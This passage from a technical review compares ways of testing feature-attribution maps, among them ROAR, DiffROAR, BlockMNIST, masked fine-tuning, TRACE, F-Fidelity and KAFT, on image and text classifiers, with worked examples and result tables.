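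Two of Muzellec and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing because they don't delete pixels. A gradient predicts how the output will change when the image changes slightly, and filtering barely worsened this prediction. Replacing the gradient with zeros or shuffling it made the error much larger. They also traced much of the fine detail to max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each window. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, so at least some of the detail does not reflect anything the network has learned.

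Smoothing also improved scores in a test where the image that should receive the attribution was known. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) placed four images in a 2-by-2 grid and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the image of the class being explained. This share rose with smoothing for integrated gradients and for gradient × input.

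Losing detail can make a map more accurate. Suppose a network uses only the left of two images, and a map assigns scores of 3, −1, 3, −1 to the pixels on the left and 2, −2, 2, −2 to those on the right. The positive scores total 6 on the left and 4 on the right, so only 60% of the positive attribution is in the correct place. Replacing both scores in each adjacent pair with their average gives 1, 1, 1, 1 on the left and zeros on the right, which raises the share to 100%. The averaged map has lost information in the sense of the data processing inequality, but it locates the evidence correctly.

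Smoothing can also move attribution to regions the network did not use. In a stricter version of the grid, Rao and colleagues processed the images separately, so that only one image could influence the explained class. Smoothing lowered the scores somewhat in this version because it spread attribution across the borders between images. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also warns that smoothing, though it gives clearer maps, may move the explanation away from the original model.

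### A baseline with the same shapes

Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation, or another measure of the possible bias, next to ROAR accuracies. They do not ask researchers to abandon ROAR. With such a measure, readers could see when a ranking of methods closely follows the smoothness of their masks, but not whether a particular smooth map is better than chance.

A random baseline with the same mask shapes would test that directly. The researcher could give each image the mask computed for a random other image from the same training or test set, then retrain as usual. The removed regions would keep their sizes, shapes and any tendency to lie near the centre, but would no longer depend on the image's content.

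Suppose a plain map leaves 60% accuracy and its exchanged masks leave 65%, while a blurred map leaves 45% and its exchanged masks leave 50%. Blurring improves the score by 15 points, but each map beats its own exchanged masks by five points, so the gain comes from the shape of the masks. If the exchanged blurred masks left 58% instead, the blurred map's advantage would be 13 points, and blurring would also have improved the choice of pixels.

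Exchanging masks between classes also removes the link between mask shape and label. Leakage would then raise accuracy only for the original masks, so comparing against this baseline would, if anything, understate how well a map locates informative pixels. The main drawback is that every attribution method would need its own baseline, which doubles the number of training runs.

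## Comparing models by retraining on top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels

Most of the experiments so far use one network to compare several attribution methods. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) instead uses one method, the plain gradient, to compare networks. It tests whether the pixels with the largest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the smallest. For ordinary networks trained on photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients were often more useful.

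### Accuracy from the top minus accuracy from the bottom

Shah and colleagues rank pixels by the size of the gradient and ignore its sign. They make two altered versions of the dataset, one in which only the top-ranked k% of each image is visible and one in which only the bottom-ranked k% is. Everything else becomes zero. They then train a new network on each version and measure its held-out accuracy on test images altered in the same way. Their score, DiffROAR, is the difference:

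DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% visible − accuracy with the bottom k% visible.

KAR measures the first accuracy, and ROAR measures the second at a removal fraction of 100% − k. A positive score means the top-ranked pixels are more useful to a new network than the bottom-ranked ones, and a negative score means they are less useful. A random ranking scores zero on average.

In the simplest of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, each input has ten numbers, and nine of them are zero. The remaining one is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and it can be in any of the first five positions. Suppose a map gives those five positions the same high score and the last five a score of zero. If only the top-ranked number is visible, it is the informative one in a fifth of the inputs. The new network gets these right and guesses half of the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 20% + 40% = 60%.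 If only the bottom-ranked number is visible, accuracy is 50%, because that number is always zero. DiffROAR is the difference between the two accuracies, 10 points.

| Map | 1 number visible | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative number first | +50 | +50 | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| All five possible positions equal | +10 | +20 | +50 | +20 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informative number last | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | 0 |

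The score can also be calculated from the ImageNet accuracies that Hooker and colleagues reported, although they ranked gradients by sign as well as size. With a tenth of the pixels visible, the score is 0.9 points for the gradient, 0.1 for a random ranking and 52 for SmoothGrad-Squared. SmoothGrad-Squared scores high entirely because its bottom-ranked tenth contains so little information, which the difference in accuracy alone does not show.

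### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. A budget limits the size of the change. For example, a budget of 2/255 lets each colour value move by at most two of its 255 steps. Shah and colleagues also trained networks with a limit on the overall size of the change.

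They used fully connected networks for SVHN and for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For photographs, they used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes. They give most results only as curves, so the numbers here are approximate.

| Dataset | DiffROAR, ordinary training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
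|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 to 30 points lower than with adversarial training (10% visible) | Positive at every level; 40 points with 5% visible and a budget of 2/255 |
| Fashion MNIST | No better than random | Positive at every level |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative when less than 40% is visible | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative when less than 40% is visible | Positive |

On the two photograph datasets, the gradients of ordinary networks also did much worse than a second baseline, the weights of a linear model, which rank pixels in the same order for every image. Larger budgets in adversarial training raised the score on all four datasets.

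Adversarial training improves scores more consistently than ordinary training produces negative ones. With 20% of the pixels visible, ordinary training gave about −5 points for DenseNet-121, but +2 for InceptionV3 and +1 for VGG-11. Adversarial training with a budget of 6/255 gave about 15 points. Ordinary ResNets stop scoring below zero when about 40% of the pixels are visible for gradients of the class output, and 30% for gradients of the loss (the error that training minimises). The first version of the paper put this level at 20%.

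The training settings of the retrained networks do not seem to explain the pattern, which stayed the same when Shah and colleagues changed the learning rate, weight decay and momentum on CIFAR-10.

Negative attribution scores cannot explain these results, because the ranking uses only their magnitudes. Shah and colleagues also restored the sign by multiplying each gradient by the sign of the pixel's value. The resulting score is positive if moving the value towards zero, the fill value, would lower the class output. This helped the ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when less than half of the image was visible, which supports the earlier point that a score's sign is informative only if it refers to the same replacement value as the test.

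### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative region is known. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, called the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

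Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted the lines in the null block as well as the digit, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always at the top. The null block is just as uninformative as before, but the gradients of ordinary networks no longer mark it. Shah and colleagues conclude that these gradients mark positions where a digit could have been, as well as the position where it is. They call this feature leakage. (It is separate from mask leakage.)

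The same thing happened with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits. Leftover randomness from the initial weights is an unlikely cause, because gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before training on the four benchmark datasets, and were at least ten times larger.

Five other attribution methods also marked the null block in BlockMNIST: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers. When the digit was always at the top, none of them marked the null block except layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet-18.

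These experiments involve no retraining on masked images, so they avoid ROAR's confounds. They are strong evidence that gradients can highlight uninformative positions, but the images are much simpler than photographs.

### Why the gradient marks empty positions

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for the artificial data, with each number replaced by a block of numbers and a little noise. Their network has one hidden layer of infinitely many rectified linear units. Earlier theory shows that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which maximizes the smallest margin of any training example for a given size of the weights. Shah and colleagues prove that some max-margin classifier has a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal can occur and zero in all other blocks. They do not prove that training always finds this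 classifier.

In the ten-number example, the classifier in the proof adds the first five numbers and multiplies the sum by a constant. The sum always equals the correct label, +1 or −1. Each of the five numbers affects the sum equally, so all five positions get the same gradient, whichever one contains the label. These gradients form the second map in the table of DiffROAR scores.

The gradient correctly describes what would happen if a small number appeared in an empty position. But it does not show which number produced the current output, since replacing the empty positions with zero changes nothing. Multiplying each gradient by its input value would solve the problem here, but not in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines.

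The evenly spread gradient still gets a positive DiffROAR score, so the theorem can explain weak results but not negative ones. The first version of the paper, however, derived an inverted ranking for an early phase of training in which mainly the output weights change. It also reports an experiment in which the label could be in any of the ten positions. If the gradient marks only the informative number, its cosine similarity with the input is 1. This similarity averaged 0.29 for ordinary networks and 1.00 for adversarially trained ones. A gradient spread evenly over ten positions would give 0.32, so the informative position got slightly less than an even share in the ordinary networks.

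Shah and colleagues have no corresponding proof for adversarial training, but the example suggests why it helps. With a budget of 0.25, an attacker can reduce the informative +1 to 0.75 and change the four other numbers to −0.25, which makes the sum −0.25 and the answer wrong. A network that ignores every number between −1/3 and 1/3 would still answer correctly, and its gradient on the original input would be non-zero only at the informative position.

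They conjecture that adversarial training with a budget close to 0.5 leads to exactly this network, but its threshold of 1/3 is too low for that budget. The network multiplies the size of each number by 3, subtracts 1, and ignores negative results. If the attacker uses the full 0.5, the informative number contributes 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and each of the other four contributes −0.5, so the answer is wrong. A threshold equal to the budget would work for any budget below 0.5, and the gradient would still mark only the informative position.

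### The explained model or the explanation method

Subtracting one retrained network's accuracy from the other's removes some of the confounds in ROAR. Both networks are trained on the same share of each image, with the same fill and training settings, so anything that lowers both accuracies equally cancels out. The score also leaves out the explained model's own accuracy, which helps when comparing models because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

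The two sets of masks can still have different shapes. Suppose a map ranks the centre of every photograph first, whatever the network. Objects tend to be near the centre, so the top tenth would usually show part of the object and the bottom tenth only the edges of the picture. DiffROAR would probably be positive, although the map contains no information about the model. Mask leakage can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of an object on the left or right, a correct map gives a DiffROAR of zero because both new networks can reach 100%, one using the object itself and the other using the location of the removed pixels.

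Mask shape may also contribute to the advantage of adversarially trained networks. When 15% of the pixels in ImageNet-10 images are visible, these networks' top-ranked pixels tend to show the shape of a fruit or the face of a monkey, while their bottom-ranked pixels often do not. For ordinary networks, the two sets look similar. Shah and colleagues do not test how much of the difference in DiffROAR comes from the shape of the mask alone, rather than the image content it reveals. One way to test this would be to swap masks between images.

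Even without these confounds, a low score would not show that the gradient describes the network badly. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on features that predict the label well but disappear when the image changes slightly. An ordinary network might rely on a faint texture spread over many neighbouring pixels. A map could rank those pixels correctly, but if only some stay visible, the texture is lost and a new network cannot use it.

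Shah and colleagues also calculated DiffROAR without retraining. The ResNets showed the same pattern as with retraining, but the fully connected networks now had positive scores after both ordinary and adversarial training. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to distribution shift and therefore prefer retraining. Another possibility is that the ordinarily trained networks did depend more on their top-ranked pixels, while a new network could learn equally well from the bottom-ranked ones.

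Researchers disagree about BlockMNIST for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues treat leakage as a fault in the network, which gives weight to irrelevant features. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) takes the same view and tries to repair the network by editing its weights, using a single cleaned image. A measure of leakage fell from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%. The network could evidently classify almost as accurately with less sensitivity to the null block. But this does not show that the null block had influenced its predictions, because a network that sums over every possible position is also sensitive to empty ones.

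Zeroing the null block left almost all predictions unchanged, which supports Shah and colleagues' view that the gradient is at fault. But this evidence is incomplete, because a class score can change without changing the predicted class. Occlusion also marked the null block, which happens only if covering part of the block changes the score.

One can also compare the networks without any attribution map. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) describes an experiment that adds an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images and then puts noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary ResNet-18 tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore changes how much a network responds to irrelevant content, so the better gradient maps of adversarially trained networks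 probably reflect a real difference between the networks.

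## Training once on random masks and keeping the model fixed

Researchers can prepare a network for missing pixels by deleting random parts of its inputs during training, without consulting any attribution map. They then keep the weights fixed, delete top-ranked features from the test inputs, and measure how far this one network's accuracy falls. Jethani and colleagues used a network trained this way to expose the one-pixel codes of L2X.

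In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth use a simple version of this method. They train a network on images with one patch deleted, then compare the drop in output for each deleted patch with that patch's attribution score. The test images are therefore altered in the same way as the training images. But deleting only one patch at a time makes redundant patches look useless.

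### Which confounds disappear

Training on random masks removes most of the distribution shift, because the network has seen images with holes throughout its training. One training run is enough for every attribution method and removal fraction, whereas the ImageNet part of ROAR took 900 runs. Since all methods are tested on the same model, differences between them can't come from variation between training runs. The holes in the training images are also unrelated to the class, so the network can't learn to predict the class from their shape.

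This last protection does not always work. If training covers a random half of each of the earlier pictures in grey, with the object on the left or the right, the network can learn from these random masks alone that an object it cannot see must be under the grey. It then still classifies every picture correctly when a correct map is used to cover the object. A fill that matches the background would prevent this, as it would in ROAR.

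Compact masks also still have an advantage, because one large hole hides more of an object than scattered holes do, regardless of how the network was trained.

Training on random masks can also change what a model depends on. In the sixteen-feature example, if each feature is missing from a training example with probability 1/2, the least-squares weights are proportional to (Σ + D)⁻¹a, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and D is its diagonal. With the same a and d as before, however, the weights hardly change. They are 0.86 for features 1 to 3, 1.08 for feature 4 and −0.11 for each of the other 12. Accuracy is 82.7% on intact inputs and 57.6% without the 12 features that contain no signal. The model trained without masks has accuracies of 84.8% and 57.7%.

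The linear model gains nothing because it must use the same weights whichever features are missing. A more flexible network could learn the best weights for each set of visible features. It would then reach 84.8% on intact inputs and 83.3% without the 12, the same as the retrained models. Deletion would make the 12 features look almost irrelevant, as ROAR does, although no weights change after training. The better a network predicts with missing features, the closer its score comes to measuring the information left in the data. The score still describes that network correctly, but a network trained without masks may depend on the same features much more.

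### Masked fine-tuning for text

Madsen and colleagues turned to this approach because retraining scores a proxy for the model that people actually use. They call the result a faithfulness-measurable model, meaning a model trained so that deletion tests of its explanations are valid. During pretraining, masked language models such as RoBERTa usually see only 12% or 15% of the words masked. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make them forget what the mask token means. The new recipe has three parts:

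1. Leave half of each training batch unmasked, so that the model stays accurate on ordinary texts.
2. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random.
3. Decide when to stop training by using two copies of the validation set, one intact and one randomly masked.

Randomly masking half of the training texts did not lower performance on intact texts in the 16 datasets tested, although training took up to about twice as many epochs. The larger version of RoBERTa was sometimes unstable on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, in up to three of five runs. Masking every training text lowered performance on intact texts and often made training unstable.

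A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a model should do at least as well on it as one that always chooses the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning met this baseline, but those with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which shows that they could not handle the masks.

At lower masking rates, the expected performance is unknown, so Madsen and colleagues examine the network's internal activations instead. They use MaSF, a statistical test developed for image networks. It records how each activation varies over randomly masked validation texts, then calculates how unusual the activations are for a text masked according to an attribution map. The test combines these results into one p-value for the whole test set, and a value below 5% counts as a sign of unfamiliar input. This check is necessary because masking according to a map might hide all the adjectives in a review, for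 example, which random masking would rarely do.

Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar, because the test may miss a shift. The test can also raise a false alarm, as it did when it flagged fully masked texts from bAbI-2 even though the model performed as expected on them. Madsen and colleagues think this happened because few of the validation texts were masked that heavily.

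### Scores above 100%

The deletion test follows Recursive ROAR, but without retraining. After masking each tenth of the tokens, the researchers compute a new map for the masked text with the same model, so every map describes the model they score. If the model uses "great" while that word is visible and "liked" once it is gone, the new map can show the change.

The table gives the relative area between curves (RACU) for the smaller RoBERTa. Signed measures, unlike absolute ones, separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it. Leave-one-out masks each word on its own and records the change in output. Beam search tries many masking orders and keeps those that score best.

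| Importance measure | RACU on SST | RACU on bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4% | 96.3% |
| Input × gradient, absolute | 23.5% | 92.0% |
| Input × gradient, signed | −12.2% | 65.7% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3% | 98.3% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6% | 136.3% |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9% | 96.3% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% | 136.0% |
| Beam search | 187.3% | 139.2% |

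A RACU of 100% was supposed to be the best possible result, because it means that performance immediately falls to the level for fully masked text. Signed measures can exceed 100% by making the model choose the wrong class. For example, if a review praises the acting as "great" but calls the plot "slow", masking "great" first leaves only the criticism. On SST, accuracy under beam search averages 56 points lower than under random masking, which puts it at roughly 25%, while guessing would give about 50%.

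Signed rankings had the opposite effect under ROAR, because a retrained network can learn to associate a leftover "slow" with positive reviews. The model trained on random masks associates "slow" with negative reviews.

The absolute measures also score higher here than under Recursive ROAR. For integrated gradients on bAbI-2, the RACU is 98.3% instead of 42.0%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but they call the comparison imperfect because the models differ and retraining leaks the label. They cannot test the conclusion directly because the deletion test would be invalid for a model without masked fine-tuning. The higher scores may therefore reflect better explanations or a test that is more sensitive to good ones.

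### Optimising the deletion order

Beam search does so well on SST partly because it searches for what the test measures. Wang and Wang (2024) do the same for image networks in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*. A deletion test uses only the order of the scores in a map, so their method, TRACE, searches for the best order directly. It deletes square patches to keep the search manageable, but an image with 49 patches still has about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders. They prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in reasonable time.

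TRACE therefore searches for a good order rather than the best one. A greedy version always deletes the patch that lowers the output most at that step. This can produce a worse order when patches are redundant. Suppose a class score of 0.9 falls by 0.1 when patch C is missing, and by 0.8 when A and B are both missing. The greedy version starts with C, because deleting only A or only B has no effect, and the scores after each deletion are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The order A, B, C gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which is better overall. The main version searches by simulated annealing, repeatedly swapping two patches in the order.

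According to Wang and Wang, even the greedy version clearly beats all existing attribution methods on deletion scores. Deletion tests are usually validated by checking whether they rank a few popular attribution methods consistently. Wang and Wang consider this circular, because the tests are meant to judge those methods. An optimised order gives a reference point that does not depend on any of them. They use it to compare test settings and find that larger patches make unfamiliar input less of a problem but also make the explanations coarser.

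The deletion order that lowers a score most may be a poor explanation. If a network was never trained on inputs with missing parts, the search may find the deletions that most disrupt its predictions. Cai and colleagues take the result as a warning that optimising the test can change the prediction greatly without describing how the model works. This criticism applies less to beam search on a model with masked fine-tuning. Even then, the later deletions show how the model responds to a heavily damaged sentence, where it may use words that it ignored in the original.

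### F-Fidelity

For a model that is already trained, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy on random masks and limit how much the test deletes:

1. Copy the explained model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with up to 10% of the features deleted at random.
2. Compute the attribution map for a test input and select its top-ranked features, for example the top 30%.
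3. Delete a random half of the selected features, but never more than 10% of the whole input. Repeat this 50 times with different random choices.
4. Subtract the copy's average accuracy after these deletions from its accuracy on intact inputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the features that were not selected.

With a good map, deleting the selected features lowers accuracy a lot, and deleting the others lowers it only a little. An image from the CIFAR-100 dataset has 1,024 pixels, so the test can delete at most 102. If the selection contains 102 pixels, the test deletes half of them, or 51. If it contains 512, half would be 256, which is over the limit, so the test deletes 102.

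The limit on deletions can also help show how many pixels matter. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, 200 equally important ones form a digit, and the test deletes half of the selected pixels, up to 50. With a correct map, the accuracy drop grows until 100 pixels are selected, then stays level up to 200 because all 50 deleted pixels still belong to the digit. Beyond 200, the selection includes background, so fewer of the deleted pixels come from the digit and the drop shrinks. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for Shapley values and see the same pattern, with smoother transitions, on coloured digits. The method assumes that the map is correct, so it can't also confirm that it is.

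### A check with explanations of known quality

Zheng and colleagues check whether a test ranks maps correctly by making maps whose correct order is known. They start with a SmoothGrad-Squared or Grad-CAM map and add random noise in steps, ending with pure noise. Noisier maps should score worse. The table shows the rank correlation between this known order and the accuracy drops from deleting top-ranked pixels, where 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse (the paper uses the opposite sign). Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

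| Dataset and starting map | Fixed model, all selected pixels deleted | ROAR | Limited random deletion, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity has or ties for the best result in every row. In three of the four rows, limited random deletion does just as well without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning makes a visible difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. There, ROAR almost completely reverses the order and ranks pure noise above the original map. Zheng and colleagues suspect that mask leakage and training problems are the cause. F-Fidelity is also unreliable in some cases, with a correlation of only 0.26 on the same dataset for maps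 from LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM.

When they kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the others, all four tests gave the correct order in all four cases. In the retraining test, keeping the top-ranked pixels is the KAR procedure, so the result supports Cai and colleagues' preference for KAR over ROAR.

One weakness of the check is that noise changes the shape of the masks as well as the quality of the maps. As noise increases, Grad-CAM's smooth blob breaks into scattered pixels, so a test that favoured compact masks would also put these maps in the correct order. Deleting a random half of the selected pixels makes the holes less solid, but they still cluster where the map's values are high, while the holes in the training images are spread over the whole picture. F-Fidelity limits the number of missing pixels but, unlike MaSF, does not check whether their arrangement is unfamiliar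 to the network.

Jethani and colleagues showed that when an attribution map is computed for the correct label, its top-ranked features can predict that label better than the whole input does. Training on random masks does not prevent this. It is a concern for a comparison on Tiny ImageNet, where both maps were computed for the correct label. Deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered accuracy by 22.9 points on average, compared with 20.2 for the plain gradient.

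On text, a fixed model without fine-tuning ranked the degraded maps almost perfectly. Text models lost little accuracy when a random tenth of the input was missing. The accuracy of one recurrent network for film reviews fell from 82.5% to 79.8%, while that of the ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.2% to 41.8%. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring this loss before choosing a test, and using the simple fixed-model test if the loss is small. That seems sensible for ranking maps, although ordinary text models do badly on fully masked input.

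F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds to compare two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet, and ROAR took 7,378. Fine-tuning F-Fidelity's copy of the model took about as long as retraining one network for ROAR. Each further method adds only about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity, compared with about 3,700 with ROAR. The ROAR times include only one retrained network per method, so a comparison at several removal fractions would widen the gap.

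### Whether the fine-tuned copy is still the explained model

F-Fidelity evaluates maps that explain the original network, but it measures accuracy on a fine-tuned copy, which Zheng and colleagues call a surrogate. The copy starts from the original network's weights, but its fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet lasted 100 epochs, as long as the original training.

The original model and its fine-tuned copy often have similar accuracy on intact inputs. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the original reached 73.2% and the copy 73.1%. But a vision transformer lost 3.3 points through fine-tuning, and a network that detects faults in boilers gained 4.2. Even two equally accurate models can use different features, as in the sixteen-feature example. The more pixels Zheng and colleagues deleted during fine-tuning, the less often the copy's predictions matched the original's, so they recommend deleting about 10%.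 They also show that Grad-CAM maps of the two networks look similar for some images, but such coarse maps could hide differences in detail.

F-Fidelity's definition of a good explanation partly explains why the method accepts a copy of the explained model. The definition compares how well the full input and the selected features determine the label in the data, and its formula does not include the explained model. The proof about the number of important pixels also assumes that the copy makes the best possible use of the visible pixels. Both the definition and this assumption bring F-Fidelity closer to the data side of the earlier dispute over Shapley values.

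A researcher who can replace the original model could avoid the mismatch by using the copy in practice and computing the maps for it, as in masked fine-tuning. If the original has to stay in use, comparing its maps with the copy's would at least show whether the two models rely on similar pixels.

### How sensitive different architectures are

The need for training on masks also depends on the architecture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A convolutional network such as a ResNet needs a complete image, so deleted pixels have to be replaced. A transformer can process the image without the tokens of the deleted patches.

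When the researchers blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs, the ResNet increasingly predicted unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions had little connection to the original ones. The transformer usually kept its prediction or predicted a related class. For a damaged picture of a flatworm, for example, it sometimes predicted "sea slug".

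Jain and colleagues then trained both networks with a random half of the patches missing. The ResNet became much more stable, while the transformer behaved almost as before. The extra training may therefore be unnecessary for transformers that can drop tokens.

They also tested whether deletion could distinguish explanations of the tested network from explanations of other networks. The explanations came from LIME, which hides parts of an image in many combinations to see how the prediction changes. They compared four sets: explanations of the tested network, of a network with the same architecture trained from a different random start, of a network with the other architecture, and random ones. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions about equally fast, so the test could not separate real explanations from random ones. On the transformer, the network's own explanations did best, followed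 by those of the network with the same architecture. The transformer result is good evidence that the test measures something specific to one network, beyond what it shares with others that have the same architecture and training data.

The advantage depends on removing whole patches. In Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the transformer used patches of 4 by 4 pixels. If a tenth of the pixels are missing at random, only about 19% of such patches remain intact (0.9¹⁶), but almost none are missing entirely, so dropping a patch would also discard pixels that remain. With the missing pixels set to zero, the transformer's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 39.9%, a large loss but smaller than the ResNet's.

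### Fine-tuning on masks made from the maps

Cai and colleagues propose a compromise between retraining and a fixed model. Their method, KAFT (Keep And Fine-Tune), keeps the top-ranked pixels, as KAR does, but starts training from the explained model's weights instead of random ones. KAFT-C changes only the last layer. |RAFT-C| also changes only the last layer, but it removes the top-ranked pixels instead of keeping them, and it ranks them by absolute score to avoid the sign problem.

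In all these variants, the training masks come from the attribution maps, so the researcher must fine-tune again for each method and removal fraction. Mask leakage also remains possible, even with KAFT-C, because a new last layer can learn to connect hole shapes with classes if the hidden layers' output reveals those shapes.

The table shows how much accuracy each scheme recovers when only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels remains.

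| Scheme | MNIST, random | MNIST, integrated gradients | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAR, all weights trained anew | 78.62 | 98.99 | 63.34 | 83.86 |
| KAFT, all weights fine-tuned | 55.95 | 98.95 | 42.17 | 69.99 |
| KAFT-C, last layer only | 32.87 | 96.47 | 19.12 | 31.57 |

Networks that can adapt less also use less of the remaining information. On CIFAR-10, networks given the pixels kept by integrated gradients reach 84% accuracy after full retraining, but only 32% when the hidden layers stay fixed. KAFT-C stays closer to the explained model but brings back much of the distribution shift. The three attribution methods tested rank in the same order under all three schemes, with integrated gradients first and the plain gradient last.

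Cai and colleagues give no measured times for the hundredfold speed-up they claim for KAFT-C. In their small experiments, they trained the last layer for 10 epochs, compared with 30, 80 and 300 for full training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Because they also used only a tenth of the training data, KAFT-C processed 30, 80 and 300 times fewer training examples. The saving in computing attribution maps is much smaller. For CIFAR-10, KAFT-C needs maps for 5,000 training images and 10,000 test images, a quarter of the 60,000 that KAR needs. With a slow attribution method, computing these maps could take most of the time.

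On ImageNet, the variants that train only the last layer showed the weakness of integrated gradients on a Swin transformer. The table shows accuracy with 40% of the pixels deleted.

| Network and pixels deleted | Random | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, lowest-ranked (higher is better) | 43.27 | 51.89 | 57.55 |
| ResNet-50, largest absolute scores (lower is better) | 43.27 | 25.72 | 22.26 |
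| Swin, lowest-ranked (higher is better) | 51.62 | 57.39 | 69.33 |
| Swin, largest absolute scores (lower is better) | 51.62 | 54.91 | 38.52 |

Cai and colleagues describe integrated gradients on the Swin transformer as nearly indistinguishable from random. That is slightly too harsh for the test that keeps top-ranked pixels, where integrated gradients beats random by almost six points. In the removal test, it does worse than random.

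They suggest that, besides cancellation between features, the output may hardly change along much of the path from the reference to the image, so most of the averaged gradients would come from that flat region. Adding noise along the path improves the result considerably, which fits both explanations. But noise also tends to make maps smoother, and larger connected regions may suit a network that processes patches. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

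The schemes differ in what they alter and in which model their scores describe:

| Scheme | Training data | Test data | Weights | Model that the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-model evaluation, including ROAD | Unaltered | Ranked features deleted | Unchanged | The explained model, on possibly unfamiliar inputs |
| ROAR and KAR | Masked using the maps | Masked in the same way | Trained anew for each method and fraction | A new model each time |
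| Recursive ROAR | Masked using maps from successive models | Masked in the same way | Trained anew in every round | A series of new models |
| KAFT | A subset, masked using the maps | Masked in the same way | All fine-tuned for each method and fraction | An adapted copy each time |
| KAFT-C and its removal counterpart | A subset, masked using the maps | Masked in the same way | Only the last layer fine-tuned | The explained model's hidden layers with an adapted last layer |
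| F-Fidelity | Masked at random | A limited random part of the ranked features deleted | All fine-tuned once | One adapted copy, shared by all methods |
| Masked fine-tuning | Half masked at random | Ranked features deleted, with maps recomputed | Fixed after fine-tuning | The explained model itself |
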